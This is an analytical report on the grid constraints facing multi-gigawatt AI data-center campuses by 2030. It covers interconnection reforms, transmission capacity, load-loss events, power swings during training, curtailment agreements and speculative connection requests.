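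On 18 June 2026, FERC sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its authority instead of issuing a national rule. FERC required the operators and their utilities to defend their existing rules or explain how they would fix them. The orders did not themselves change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the decision as less than the Trump administration had wanted. However, Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

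FERC asked for clearer study procedures, more information about upgrade costs and new services for loads that can reduce their draw. It also wanted agreements that would stop costs from shifting to other customers. White & Case says large customers would have to guarantee a minimum contribution to the utility's transmission costs.

Major grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM's proposal includes the one-year joint review, while other operators' proposals focus on flexible loads, customers that bring their own generation, and cost transparency (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC has left the original rulemaking open. McGuireWoods notes that FERC could still adopt nationwide rules, which would cover areas without a regional operator, such as most of the Southeast.

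These reforms will probably do little to help the largest campuses of 2030. FERC told PJM to avoid disrupting existing agreements and to allow time for nearly complete ones, so the new procedures will mainly affect later requests. If PJM started its first joint review in mid-2027, developers would have their agreements in mid-2028. That could be early enough for a new 1 GW campus, but is probably too late for a 2 GW campus.

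### Working backward from December 2030

The latest date for a request depends on the time needed for studies, for building the first part of the connection, and for filling the campus with working chips:

latest application = deadline − growth after first power − first-stage construction − studies and agreement

The table applies this to new campuses with 2 or 3 GW of IT power, each starting with 300 MW. The fast case assumes PJM's proposed 12-month process, one year to build the first stage, and growth of 75 MW a month, the average at Colossus 2. Building the first stage in a year is realistic only where the existing lines and substations have spare capacity. The slow case doubles the study and construction times and assumes growth of 55 MW a month, the rate at Abilene.

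| Step complete by the end of | 2 GW, fast | 2 GW, slow | 3 GW, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | January 2027 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
| Screening and deposits | April 2027 | November 2024 | March 2026 |
| Load and facilities studies | December 2027 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| Agreement | January 2028 | May 2026 | December 2026 |
| First 300 MW energized | January 2029 | May 2028 | December 2027 |
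| Full capacity energized | December 2030 | December 2030 | December 2030 |

A new 3 GW campus would therefore need a signed agreement this month, even in the fast case. A 4 GW campus would already need to be running its first 300 MW. Developers could beat these dates by adding capacity faster than Colossus 2 has, but the utility would have to deliver power just as quickly. In the fast 2 GW case, the utility has 35 months from the agreement to deliver the full supply, slightly less time than TVA took to start the first generator at Kingston in the 1950s.

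In Texas, a developer with an allocation from Batch Zero in April 2027 could still meet the fast schedule for 2 GW. LLI Radar expects ERCOT to start preparing the next batch in June 2027 at the earliest. If that batch also takes about nine months, its results will come in March 2028, two months after the latest date for an agreement.

Smaller projects can apply later. A developer could apply for a new 1 GW campus as late as March 2028 in the fast case, but would have had to apply by November 2025 in the slow case. The owner of a working 1 GW campus could request a second gigawatt as late as November 2027 in the fast case.

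## Whether transmission can deliver several gigawatts to one point

A utility can serve a multi-gigawatt campus only if its lines can carry that much power to the site. Grids already deliver several gigawatts to small areas. Data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, have a maximum load of 4,248 MW, according to figures from the utility Dominion that accompany Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. But those data centers draw power from many substations, and Dominion had years to build those substations. A 5 GW campus would need even more power at a single site by 2030. It could also disturb the grid by disconnecting suddenly or by changing its draw every few seconds during training.

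### What limits a line

Current heats a line's conductors, making them stretch and sag toward the ground, and too much heat permanently weakens the metal. This sets a thermal limit on the current a line can carry, which is the same for short and long lines. MISO (2023), the grid operator for much of the Midwest, gives typical limits of 1,793 megavolt-amperes (MVA) for one 345-kilovolt (kV) circuit and 6,625 MVA for a 765 kV line. One MVA delivers one megawatt if voltage and current rise and fall together, and less if they don't.

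Long lines usually reach other limits first. Voltage drops along a heavily loaded line, and equipment at the far end may stop working properly. Capacitor banks near the load can raise the voltage again, but only up to a point. The generators at both ends must also keep turning in step. If the voltage is the same at each end, the power that an alternating-current line carries is approximately

P = V² × sin δ / X

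where V is the voltage, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to changes in current) and δ is the angle by which the voltage at the receiving end lags behind. More power means a larger angle. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the line nears its maximum, and a disturbance can push the generators out of step. Reactance grows with length, so a line twice as long carries half as much power at the same angle. Doubling the voltage quadruples the power.

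Engineers compare transmission lines by their *surge impedance loading* (SIL), the load at which a line supplies as much reactive power as it consumes. Reactive power maintains the line's electric and magnetic fields. According to AEP (2023), a utility with a large 765 kV network, SIL is 960 MW for a 500 kV line and 2,380 MW for a 765 kV line. An existing Texas design with two 345 kV circuits has an SIL of 860 MW, or 430 MW per circuit. On the St. Clair curve, a standard planning tool, a line's practical limit is about three times its SIL at 50 miles, twice its SIL at 100 miles and equal to its SIL at 300 miles.

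| Line | 50 miles | 100 miles | 300 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 kV, one circuit | 1,290 MW | 860 MW | 430 MW |
| 500 kV | 2,880 MW | 1,920 MW | 960 MW |
| 765 kV | 6,600 MW (thermal limit) | 4,760 MW | 2,380 MW |

These are rough planning values, and a line's capacity depends on its design as well as its voltage. AEP's newer 345 kV design has an SIL of 670 MW per circuit, more than 50% higher than that of the older design. High-voltage direct-current lines avoid the loading limit that falls as AC lines get longer, but they need expensive converter stations at each end.

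### How many lines a 5 GW campus needs

Load studies test the grid with any one element out of service, a rule that planners call N-1. The remaining lines must therefore be able to carry the whole load:

number of circuits = (load / capacity per circuit, rounded up) + 1

For 5 GW from 100-mile circuits at 345 kV, this gives 5,000 MW / 860 MW per circuit = 5.8, which rounds up to 6. Adding 1 makes 7 circuits. The other cases use the same calculation.

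| Line | 50 miles | 100 miles | 300 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 kV | 5 circuits | 7 circuits | 13 circuits |
| 500 kV | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 765 kV | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A 5 GW connection would support 3.6 to 4.2 GW of IT power, depending on the PUE. At 100 miles, a single 765 kV line can carry about 5% less than 5 GW, so 240 MW of dependable on-site generation could reduce the number of lines needed from three to two.

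A campus may need more circuits than the table gives. Two 345 kV circuits often share a row of towers, and planners may have to assume that one accident takes out both. Power also divides between parallel lines according to their reactance, so one line can reach its limit while another still has unused capacity. The campus needs spare transformers too, and the network feeding the lines must have 5 GW available. On lines that already serve other customers, the campus can use only the remaining capacity.

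A campus next to a strong 765 kV substation may need only short new connections, while a remote site with cheap land may need hundreds of miles of new line.

### When a large load disappears

Generation on a grid has to match demand at every moment. If a large customer suddenly disconnects, the generators speed up and the frequency rises above the normal 60 Hz. Voltage also rises, because the lines are carrying less power.

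On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center load disappeared from the grid in Northern Virginia. A failed lightning arrestor on a 230 kV line set off the event, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the binding reliability standards for the US grid, subject to FERC's approval. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried several times to reconnect it, as it normally does in case a fault has cleared by itself. This fault was permanent, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than 70 milliseconds.

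Many of the data centers had a control that counts such dips and, typically after three within a minute, switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz. Operators switched off capacitor banks to lower the voltage, and the grid had no serious problems.

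A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM puts the loss at about 1.5 GW, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as saying it was 1.8 GW.

The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026. Improperly tightened bolts had probably caused a connection on another 230 kV line to overheat, and a conductor pulled loose. The protection system cleared the fault within 50 milliseconds, but 2,970 MW of data-center load switched to backup power. The voltage then rose so much that another 1,099 MW left the grid about a minute later. The net loss was roughly 3,800 MW, or 22% of all the load in Dominion's area. Wharton reports that the frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz and that regional supply and demand were back in balance within nine minutes. The customers reconnected within half an hour.

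Grid planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of generation, not load. NERC's frequency standard has been based on losing up to 4.5 GW of generation on the eastern grid and, in Texas, about 2.75 GW, the size of two large nuclear units. If a 5 GW campus disconnected all at once, the lost load would exceed both figures.

The eastern grid could probably absorb the change in frequency from losing 5 GW of load. If frequency rose by as much per gigawatt lost as it did in 2024 and 2026, it would rise by about 0.12 to 0.16 Hz. Local voltage would be a bigger concern, as it was in Virginia, where high voltage caused the second wave of disconnections. The Texas grid is much smaller. Losing 5 GW of load there, about 6% of the grid's record demand, could raise the frequency enough to make power plants disconnect as well.

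The Virginia losses involved many separate data centers. A campus with one owner and identical protection settings would be more likely to disconnect as a single block. Its owner could reduce this risk by adjusting the controls that count dips, and by using batteries that carry the load through a short dip and then return the load to the grid. These measures would be much cheaper than building more transmission lines.

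### New rules for staying connected

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert listing seven "essential actions" for grid companies, on matters such as monitoring equipment and computer models of data centers. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) points out that companies face no penalty for ignoring these actions. Six days before the July event, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to submit binding standards for computing loads.

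The draft standards apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But this first set will not include *ride-through* requirements, which specify how severe a voltage or frequency disturbance a data center must tolerate without disconnecting. NERC expects to add those in 2027.

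Rather than wait, PJM (2026) asked FERC on 16 November to approve its own ride-through rules from 16 January 2027. New computing loads of 50 MW or more would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would normally have a year. PJM says the July event would have had smaller effects if data centers had followed these rules. ERCOT has also developed ride-through requirements, and Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) describes the detailed computer models that ERCOT requires to check compliance.

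A campus planned for 2030 will therefore probably have to meet binding ride-through requirements. These will require more equipment and testing, but they should also make grid operators more willing to connect several gigawatts at one point.

### Power swings during training

A campus can also disturb the grid while it stays connected, because its power draw rises and falls with each training update. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that most of the variation measured on a large training job was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every 0.33 to 5 seconds. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW run, with an update every 4.8 seconds, would be at the slow end of that range.

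The timing matters because parts of a power system have natural frequencies, like a child's swing, and small pushes at the right rhythm can build up a large movement.

| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant parts of the grid, against each other over long lines |
| About 1–2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants |
| About 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine-generator shaft, which twist against each other |

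Repeated twisting can fatigue or break a turbine shaft. A training job's main power swings are slower than this twisting, but *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that some jobs also fluctuate at 5 to 30 Hz while the chips are computing. The paper's simulations on three model grids focus on the slower swings, which can make generators oscillate against one another.

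In January 2019, a faulty unit at a Florida power plant drove oscillations of about 200 MW until operators shut it down, according to Choukse and colleagues. The incident caused no serious disruption. A 5 GW campus running one job with 80% swings would vary by 4 GW, 20 times the Florida oscillations. Power plants cannot follow such changes. Generators need between 1 and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand, according to NVIDIA. Jensen and colleagues report that concerns about instability have already led to the rejection of some data-center projects.

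### Remedies for the swings

Software can keep the chips busy during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program, Firefly, that runs extra matrix multiplications whenever activity on a GPU drops. It could hold the chip at its full rated power, and it slowed training by less than 5%. But the extra calculations waste electricity, and a fault in the program can crash the training job. Firefly also takes up processor time because it checks each GPU every millisecond. Ardestani and colleagues at Meta tested a similar program on a large training cluster, and it removed the training pulses completely.

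Nvidia's GB200 chips have a built-in alternative that lets the operator set a minimum power level and limit how fast the chip's draw changes. Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real chips with an artificial load and a floor of 65% of rated power. In a simulation using power data from their large training job, a 90% floor raised energy use by 10.5%. The extra energy use raises the campus's average draw, but not necessarily the peak capacity it needs.

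The hardware's minimum power can be set no higher than 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can reach 110%, so power can still vary by about 20% of the rating. A 100 MW job would need stricter control if the utility allowed it to vary by only 10 MW.

Views also differ on how long the feature lasts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives a service life of one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life "reasonable" next to the five years a GPU typically lasts, but say that only real use will show how long it is. Both have an interest in the answer, because Oracle was presenting its own software and several of Choukse's coauthors work for Nvidia.

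Batteries or capacitors in each rack avoid most of the waste. They charge while the chips communicate and discharge while the chips compute, which can also lower the peak draw. Choukse and colleagues only simulated this approach. Jensen and colleagues designed a rack power supply that turns an 80% drop in power draw within milliseconds into a gradual change over tens of seconds.

Storage is better suited to short swings than to starting or stopping an entire job. A battery would have to absorb only about 1.1 MWh to cover a 4 GW drop for one second. But if a 5 GW job crashed and the campus could reduce its draw by no more than 20 MW a minute, the limit in the Southwest Power Pool, the reduction would take more than four hours. A battery would have to absorb about 10.4 GWh in that time, or the chips would have to use that energy on useless work. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend rack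 storage for the regular swings and GPU controls for longer ramps.

The power swings look solvable, with a loss of a few percent of performance or up to about a tenth more energy use. But nobody has yet published results from a synchronized job of several gigawatts, so utilities have good reason to demand tests as a campus grows.

### New lines before 2031

Permits can take much longer than construction. AEP proposed its 765 kV line between Wyoming, West Virginia, and Jacksons Ferry, Virginia, in 1990. According to Modern Power Systems, AEP spent 13 years getting permits and just under three years building the line, at a total cost of $306 million. This case was unusually slow, but a line that takes about three years to build would still need its permits by about the beginning of 2028 to be finished by the end of 2030.

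Several major transmission projects have target dates around 2030. A campus needs most of its lines well before then, but it could start on existing capacity and add a new line later if the utility finishes on time.

| Planned line | Target or status | Use for a campus before 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's 765 kV line toward Northern Virginia, approved in February 2025 | June 2029 at approval | Possible, but a whole region needs the power |
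| 765 kV lines into the Permian Basin in West Texas, approved in April 2025 | 2030 at approval | Possible if there are no delays |
| MISO's 765 kV network, approved in December 2024 | 2032–2034 at approval | Too late |
| Wyoming Intertie, 106 miles | Proposed, with a conditional federal loan | Doubtful, and too small for 5 GW |

The Wyoming project would link the eastern and western grids with 1.8 GW of capacity. In November 2026, the Department of Energy offered it a conditional loan of up to $2.8 billion (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers $2.8B Conditional Loan for 1.8-GW Wyoming Link*). Even if the line opened in time, it could supply only about a third of a 5 GW campus's power.

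The Virginia and Texas lines have tight schedules. PJM allowed a little over four years from approval to operation for the Virginia lines, about a quarter of the time AEP needed for Jacksons Ferry. Both sets of lines are meant to strengthen regional networks, so a campus would have to compete with oil producers, homes and other data centers for the new capacity.

AEP has a better starting point because it already runs a large 765 kV network, and it plans a 765 kV project for the campus at the former Portsmouth enrichment site. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that AEP's contracted large loads rose 22% to 84 GW, mainly because of a 10.4 GW data center in Ohio. A 10.4 GW load would need four 765 kV lines, by the 100-mile figures above, if it drew all its power from the grid.

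## Connecting sooner by agreeing to curtail

Utilities size their power plants and lines for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of that capacity is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, found that average demand on 22 large US grids was about 53% of the peak. A campus that wants full power at every hour adds to the peak, so the utility may have to build new lines, transformers or power plants before connecting it. If the campus agrees to cut its draw when the grid is short of power, the utility may be able to connect it now and finish the upgrades later.

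This kind of connection is called *non-firm* service. A campus with it still counts in full toward the 2030 record, because it can draw its full power almost all the time.

### How much new load could fit

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal in their areas. Together these cover about 95% of US peak demand. For each area, the researchers took the highest summer and winter demand of the nine years as the most the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and calculated how much of it would go over the limit:

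curtailment rate = Σ max(0, D + L − S) / (8,760 × L)

where D is existing demand in a given hour, L is the new load, S is the seasonal limit, and the sum covers all the hours in a year. If existing demand is 95 GW, the limit is 100 GW and the new load is 10 GW, the new load has to cut its draw by 5 GW for that hour. The researchers adjusted L until the average rate over the nine years matched a chosen level.

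| Curtailment rate | New load, all 22 areas | PJM | ERCOT | SPP | Hours a year with any curtailment | Average length of an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 13.3 GW | 6.5 GW | 7.7 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 17.8 GW | 10.0 GW | 9.7 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 23.6 GW | 14.7 GW | 12.0 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The percentages are shares of the new load's annual energy, not of its hours. Curtailing 0.25% removes as much energy as 22 hours at zero power, but in the study the cuts fall across 85 hours and are mostly partial. At all three levels, the average cut is about a quarter of the new load.

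That average can mislead because some hours require much deeper cuts. In the Duke results for 98 GW, the new load has to fall by more than 25% in 71 of the 177 hours, and by more than half in 22 of them. Data centers that could never cut more than 25% would therefore unlock less than 98 GW. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) states that data centers could unlock up to 100 GW by reducing their power use by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year, but in the Duke results a 25% cut is not enough in every hour.

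### Why regional headroom does not settle the case for one site

In the Duke study, Norris and colleagues treat each region as if power could flow freely to any point in it. They warn that a new load could stay within the regional limit and still overload local lines, and that their results don't show how much load a grid could connect without new lines. They also leave out limits on how quickly power plants can start and change their output.

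Some of the study's other assumptions are cautious. Grid operators plan for more than the highest demand they have seen, so the true limit may be higher than the historical peak. But in PJM, part of that reserve is already gone, since its latest capacity auction fell 6.8 GW short of the reliability target. Many projects will also compete for the same headroom. PJM expects data centers to add 30 GW to peak demand by 2030, more than the 23.6 GW of headroom the study finds there even at 1% curtailment.

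For a single large campus, the lines into the site matter most. By the planning values used earlier, a 5 GW campus needs seven 345 kV circuits of 100 miles each, one of them a spare. If the campus could cut its draw quickly after a failure, it could do without the spare but would still need the other six circuits. If one of those six failed, the remaining five could carry 4.3 GW, so the campus would have to shed 700 MW, or 14% of its load.

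Curtailment can therefore replace spare transmission capacity, but not the lines that carry the load every day. A curtailment caused by a broken line may also last far longer than the roughly two hours typical in the Duke study, because it ends only when the utility repairs the line.

### Ways to cut a campus's draw

| Method | Effect on a training run | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the chips | Continues at lower speed | Other equipment still uses power |
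| Pause the job | Stops, then resumes from a saved state | Chips stand idle |
| Use fewer chips | Continues on a smaller cluster | Requires saving and restarting |
| Move work to another site | Continues elsewhere | Requires spare chips there |
| Batteries | None until they run down | Long events need very large batteries |
| On-site generators | None | Fuel, air pollution and permits |

Slowing the chips is the simplest way to cut a large training run's power use. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, measured how much this slows training in 131 runs on up to 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs. They limited each chip to between 200 and 700 watts and divided the percentage drop in power by the percentage drop in training speed. A ratio above 1 means that speed falls by a smaller percentage than power.

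The ratio was above 1 for every job, ranging from 1.10 to 2.67. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text. At that ratio, a 25% cut in GPU power slows training by roughly 20%. For pretraining mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, the median was 1.43. Under a power limit, the H200 slows its calculations but runs its memory at nearly full speed, so jobs that spend more time waiting for memory slow down less.

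But the grid operator cares about the power of the whole site, and GPUs account for only about 41% of that at a PUE of 1.4. If only the GPUs used less power, a 25% cut at the site would require a 61% cut in GPU power. The real figure should be lower, because cooling needs fall as the chips produce less heat. If cooling and electrical losses fell in proportion to IT power, GPU power would have to fall by about 44%.

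Batteries and generators let the chips keep running at full speed during a curtailment, because only the draw from the grid has to fall. A campus with 1 GW of facility power would need 625 MWh of storage to cover a 25% cut for two and a half hours, and 4,000 MWh to cover a 40% cut for ten hours.

### Field trials

Emerald AI, a start-up that sells software for controlling how much power AI clusters use, has run the best-documented trials, with Nvidia and several utilities. These trials are part of DCFlex, a program EPRI started in October 2024 to test flexible data centers. By February 2026, the program had grown to nine demonstration sites, according to EPRI (2026).

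| Trial | Hardware | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs | 25% cut for three hours |
| London, December 2025 | 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs, 130 kW | 30% cut within 40 seconds; cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours |
| Virginia to Illinois, during a winter peak | Nvidia H100 GPUs in Virginia | 10% of live user traffic moved to Illinois |

In Phoenix, Colangelo and colleagues ran a mix of training, fine-tuning and inference (running finished models for users). They sorted the jobs into four tiers, which allowed average slowdowns of 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% over three to six hours. The local utilities asked for a 25% cut in power for three hours, with 15-minute ramps at each end and no surge in demand afterward. The software slowed some jobs, paused others or gave them fewer chips. It met the power target in all 33 experiments, and no job slowed by more than its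 tier allowed.

This result is weaker for training than it sounds, because all the pretraining jobs were in the 50% tier. The researchers had also measured each job's response to power cuts beforehand, and they measured only the GPUs' power, not the whole data center's.

The London trial was harder in several ways. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes 22 events over five days, during which the cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets. The control software did not know when jobs would start or finish, and some requests came without warning. One event simulated the sudden loss of generation after a lightning strike in 2019, and another simulated the surge in demand when British television viewers switch on their kettles at half-time. The software estimated the power used by whole racks, including processors and network equipment. Important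 jobs ran at almost full speed because less important ones absorbed the cuts.

A campus that devotes all its chips to one run has no lower-priority jobs to slow down, and it can't slow only some of the chips, because the rest would have to wait for them. The London cluster was also only about one eight-thousandth of a gigawatt. The trials show that control software can follow a grid operator's instructions precisely, but they are only indirect evidence about a single run on hundreds of thousands of chips.

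A larger test is planned at Aurora, an Nvidia site of nearly 100 MW in Virginia. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* calls the London trial Aurora's blueprint. S&P Global (2025) reports that EPRI will test whether Aurora can reduce its power use while keeping critical training and inference running.

### What curtailment costs a training run

Abilene's hardware can perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year at 40% utilization. The table applies the Duke study's curtailment rates to a year-long job that uses the entire campus. If the operator slows the chips just enough to meet each request, and speed falls in proportion to site power, the share of FLOP lost equals the curtailment rate. If the operator pauses the whole job whenever the grid needs a cut of any size, the loss depends on how many hours include a cut.

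Each pause also adds time to save the run's state and restart the run. Colangelo and colleagues treated this time as negligible in Phoenix because curtailment was rare and training jobs often run for days or weeks. The last column assumes half an hour per pause. Dividing the hours of curtailment by the average length of an event gives about 50 pauses a year at the 0.25% rate and 146 at 1%.

| Curtailment rate | Loss from slowing | Loss from pausing | Loss from pausing, with restarts |
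|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.25%, or 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.0%, or 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.3%, or 3.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1% | 1%, or 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4.2%, or 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5.0%, or 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The loss from slowing could be somewhat larger or smaller than this. With the median ratio for dense models, the loss at the 0.25% rate would be about 0.2% if all equipment used proportionally less power, and nearly 0.5% if only the GPUs used less. Restarts matter more for an operator that pauses. If each restart took two hours, the total loss at the 1% rate would be 7.5%.

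A shorter run could lose much more or almost nothing, depending on its dates. In the area of Arizona Public Service, one of Phoenix's utilities, 92% of curtailment falls between June and August. With that seasonal pattern and the average number of hours, a 100-day run over the summer would lose about 17% of its time to pauses and restarts at the 1% rate, or a little over 3% if the operator slowed the chips instead. A run that started in the fall would lose very little, so developers who can choose their dates can easily reduce the loss.

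### What an earlier start is worth

Connecting a year earlier would give a campus like Abilene an extra year of computing, or 2.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, about 20 times the largest annual loss in the table. Even if the operator paused the whole site at the 1% rate for seven years, it would lose about 35% of one year's output. The campus would therefore gain more computing than it lost if the agreement brought the connection forward by more than about four months. If the operator slowed the chips instead, connecting less than one month earlier would be enough.

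This assumes the developer has chips ready to install. If it could use them at another site in the meantime, the earlier connection is worth less.

An earlier start could also make a campus much larger by the end of 2030. An extra year adds 900 MW of IT power at the 75 MW a month that Colossus 2 has averaged since first power, or 660 MW at Abilene's 55 MW a month. With that extra year, the fast schedule worked out earlier, in which a developer applies in January 2027, would reach 2.9 GW by the deadline instead of 2 GW. But even with an agreement to curtail, the campus would need lines and substations that can carry the extra power.

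### Who offers flexible connections

| Grid operator or utility | Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPP, Great Plains | Non-firm service for large loads | FERC approved it in 2026 |
| ERCOT, Texas | Loads that ERCOT can turn down | More than 750 MW of computing load had registered by 2023 |
| PG&E, California | Flex Connect, which offers faster access to some flexible loads | Pilot announced in 2024 |
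| MISO, Midwest | Flexible connections and transmission service | Proposed in August 2026 |
| PJM, Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest | Connection without enough new generation, with cuts in a shortage | FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 |

SPP's offer is the most relevant to a new AI campus. *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service* (Howland, 2026) reports that a customer can use the service for up to seven years while obtaining firm service. SPP says its new procedures can lead to a connection agreement within 90 days, compared with the 12 months PJM has proposed for its joint review. The Duke study found less headroom in SPP than in PJM, but developers can already apply to use the headroom in SPP.

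The Texas and California entries come from Norris and colleagues. The computing load in Texas was mostly cryptocurrency mining, and miners lose little by switching off when power is expensive, so they are poor evidence of how willing AI companies would be to curtail. MISO's proposal appears in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), a paper on how much AI work can dependably reduce its power use.

More offers may follow. In its June 2026 orders, FERC told grid operators to consider interim or non-firm service during construction, according to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration*.

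Few AI sites are known to have agreed to curtail in exchange for a faster connection. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) cites Google's announcement that it had signed agreements for 1 GW of *demand response*, in which customers reduce their use at a utility's request. The 1 GW appears to be a company-wide total, and such agreements do not necessarily bring a faster connection. In July 2026, Texas regulators approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on condition that it cut its power use rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). No public agreement yet appears to put a single campus of 1 GW or more on non-firm service.

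### Objections and replies

At EPRI's estimate of about $37 billion per gigawatt, spread over five years, a 1 GW campus wastes around $850,000 for every hour its chips sit idle. Norris and colleagues say data centers have rarely joined demand-response programs, partly because the payments were too small to make up for such losses. Connecting earlier is worth much more than those payments. By the same accounting, pausing at the 1% rate costs about $370 million a year, while a year's delay leaves $7.4 billion worth of equipment idle. But once the campus could get firm service, its owner would have little reason to keep curtailing.

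Interruptions could also harm long training runs. Saving the run's state before a pause should prevent any loss of completed work, as it did in Phoenix, but the largest training job there used only 64 GPUs. Restarting a frontier run involves thousands of times as many chips, and more of them may fail to restart. Slowing the chips avoids restarts, so it is safer for moderate cuts, but it may not be enough when the grid needs a cut of more than half.

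The grid operator also has reason to be wary of very fast cuts. A 1 GW campus that matched the London trial would shed 300 MW in 40 seconds, more than 20 times as fast as SPP normally allows, which could disturb local voltage. The operator can plan for this by setting the speed of each cut in the contract, and site batteries can smooth the change. Most shortages at peak demand are predictable enough for the campus to reduce power gradually, but line and power plant failures are not.

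Many campuses would probably comply by running backup generators, which usually burn diesel and pollute the air nearby. DCFlex plans to test hydrotreated vegetable oil as a cleaner fuel, according to EPRI Journal (2025). Regulators can refuse to allow the practice. Norris and colleagues cite a 2023 report that Virginia's environmental regulators had dropped a plan to let data centers rely on diesel generators, so a developer there may have to use batteries or reduce computing instead.

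Pollution could be worse if developers left the grid. Pomerantz (2026), in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid*, argues for faster grid access in exchange for flexible operation. He says a 7.6 GW off-grid gas project that Amazon is reportedly developing in West Texas would probably become the country's largest single source of carbon emissions. An off-grid 1 GW campus running at full load would need 8,760 GWh a year from its own gas plant, while the same campus on the grid, curtailed at the 1% rate, would need at most 88 GWh a year from its backup generators.

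## Separating real power requests from speculative ones

By August 2026, developers had asked to connect about 474 GW of large loads to the Texas grid, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of that was for data centers. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* points out that the total is not a forecast of what developers will build. Utilities and grid operators have to work out how much of it is real before they plan new lines and power plants.

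### How one campus becomes four requests

Suppose an AI company wants to build one 1 GW campus but has not chosen a location. It applies to two utilities to find out which can connect it sooner. Two land developers hope to win the company as a tenant, and each applies for 1 GW at its own site.

| Applicant | Utility | Request | Eventually built |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | A | 1 GW | 1 GW |
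| AI company | B | 1 GW | 0 |
| First land developer | C | 1 GW | 0 |
| Second land developer | D | 1 GW | 0 |
| Total | | 4 GW | 1 GW |

None of these requests is dishonest, and each utility sees only the one it received. If all four utilities include their 1 GW request in a regional forecast, the forecast will count 4 GW for one campus. Even if each utility counts only half of its request, the forecast will still include 2 GW for that campus.

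It makes sense for developers to apply early and file several requests because applying costs so little. Four applications to the Southwest Power Pool would require a total of $1.34 million in fees and deposits, about what a finished 1 GW campus loses when its chips sit idle for an hour and a half. A land developer also has good reason to apply before it has a tenant, since a site with a grid connection is much easier to lease.

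### How far requests exceed reality

ERCOT publishes the clearest breakdown of a queue. Data Center Frontier gives its figures for April 2026, when applications totaled 445.8 GW.

| Status of the request | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Met ERCOT's planning requirements | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
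| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The last row should not be read as a success rate, because the applications run through 2033 and most are too recent for anyone to have built the project. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) puts ERCOT's requests at 41 GW in early 2024 and 99 GW a year later. The requests then grew almost fivefold in 18 months, while the grid's record demand rose only from 85.5 GW to 91 GW.

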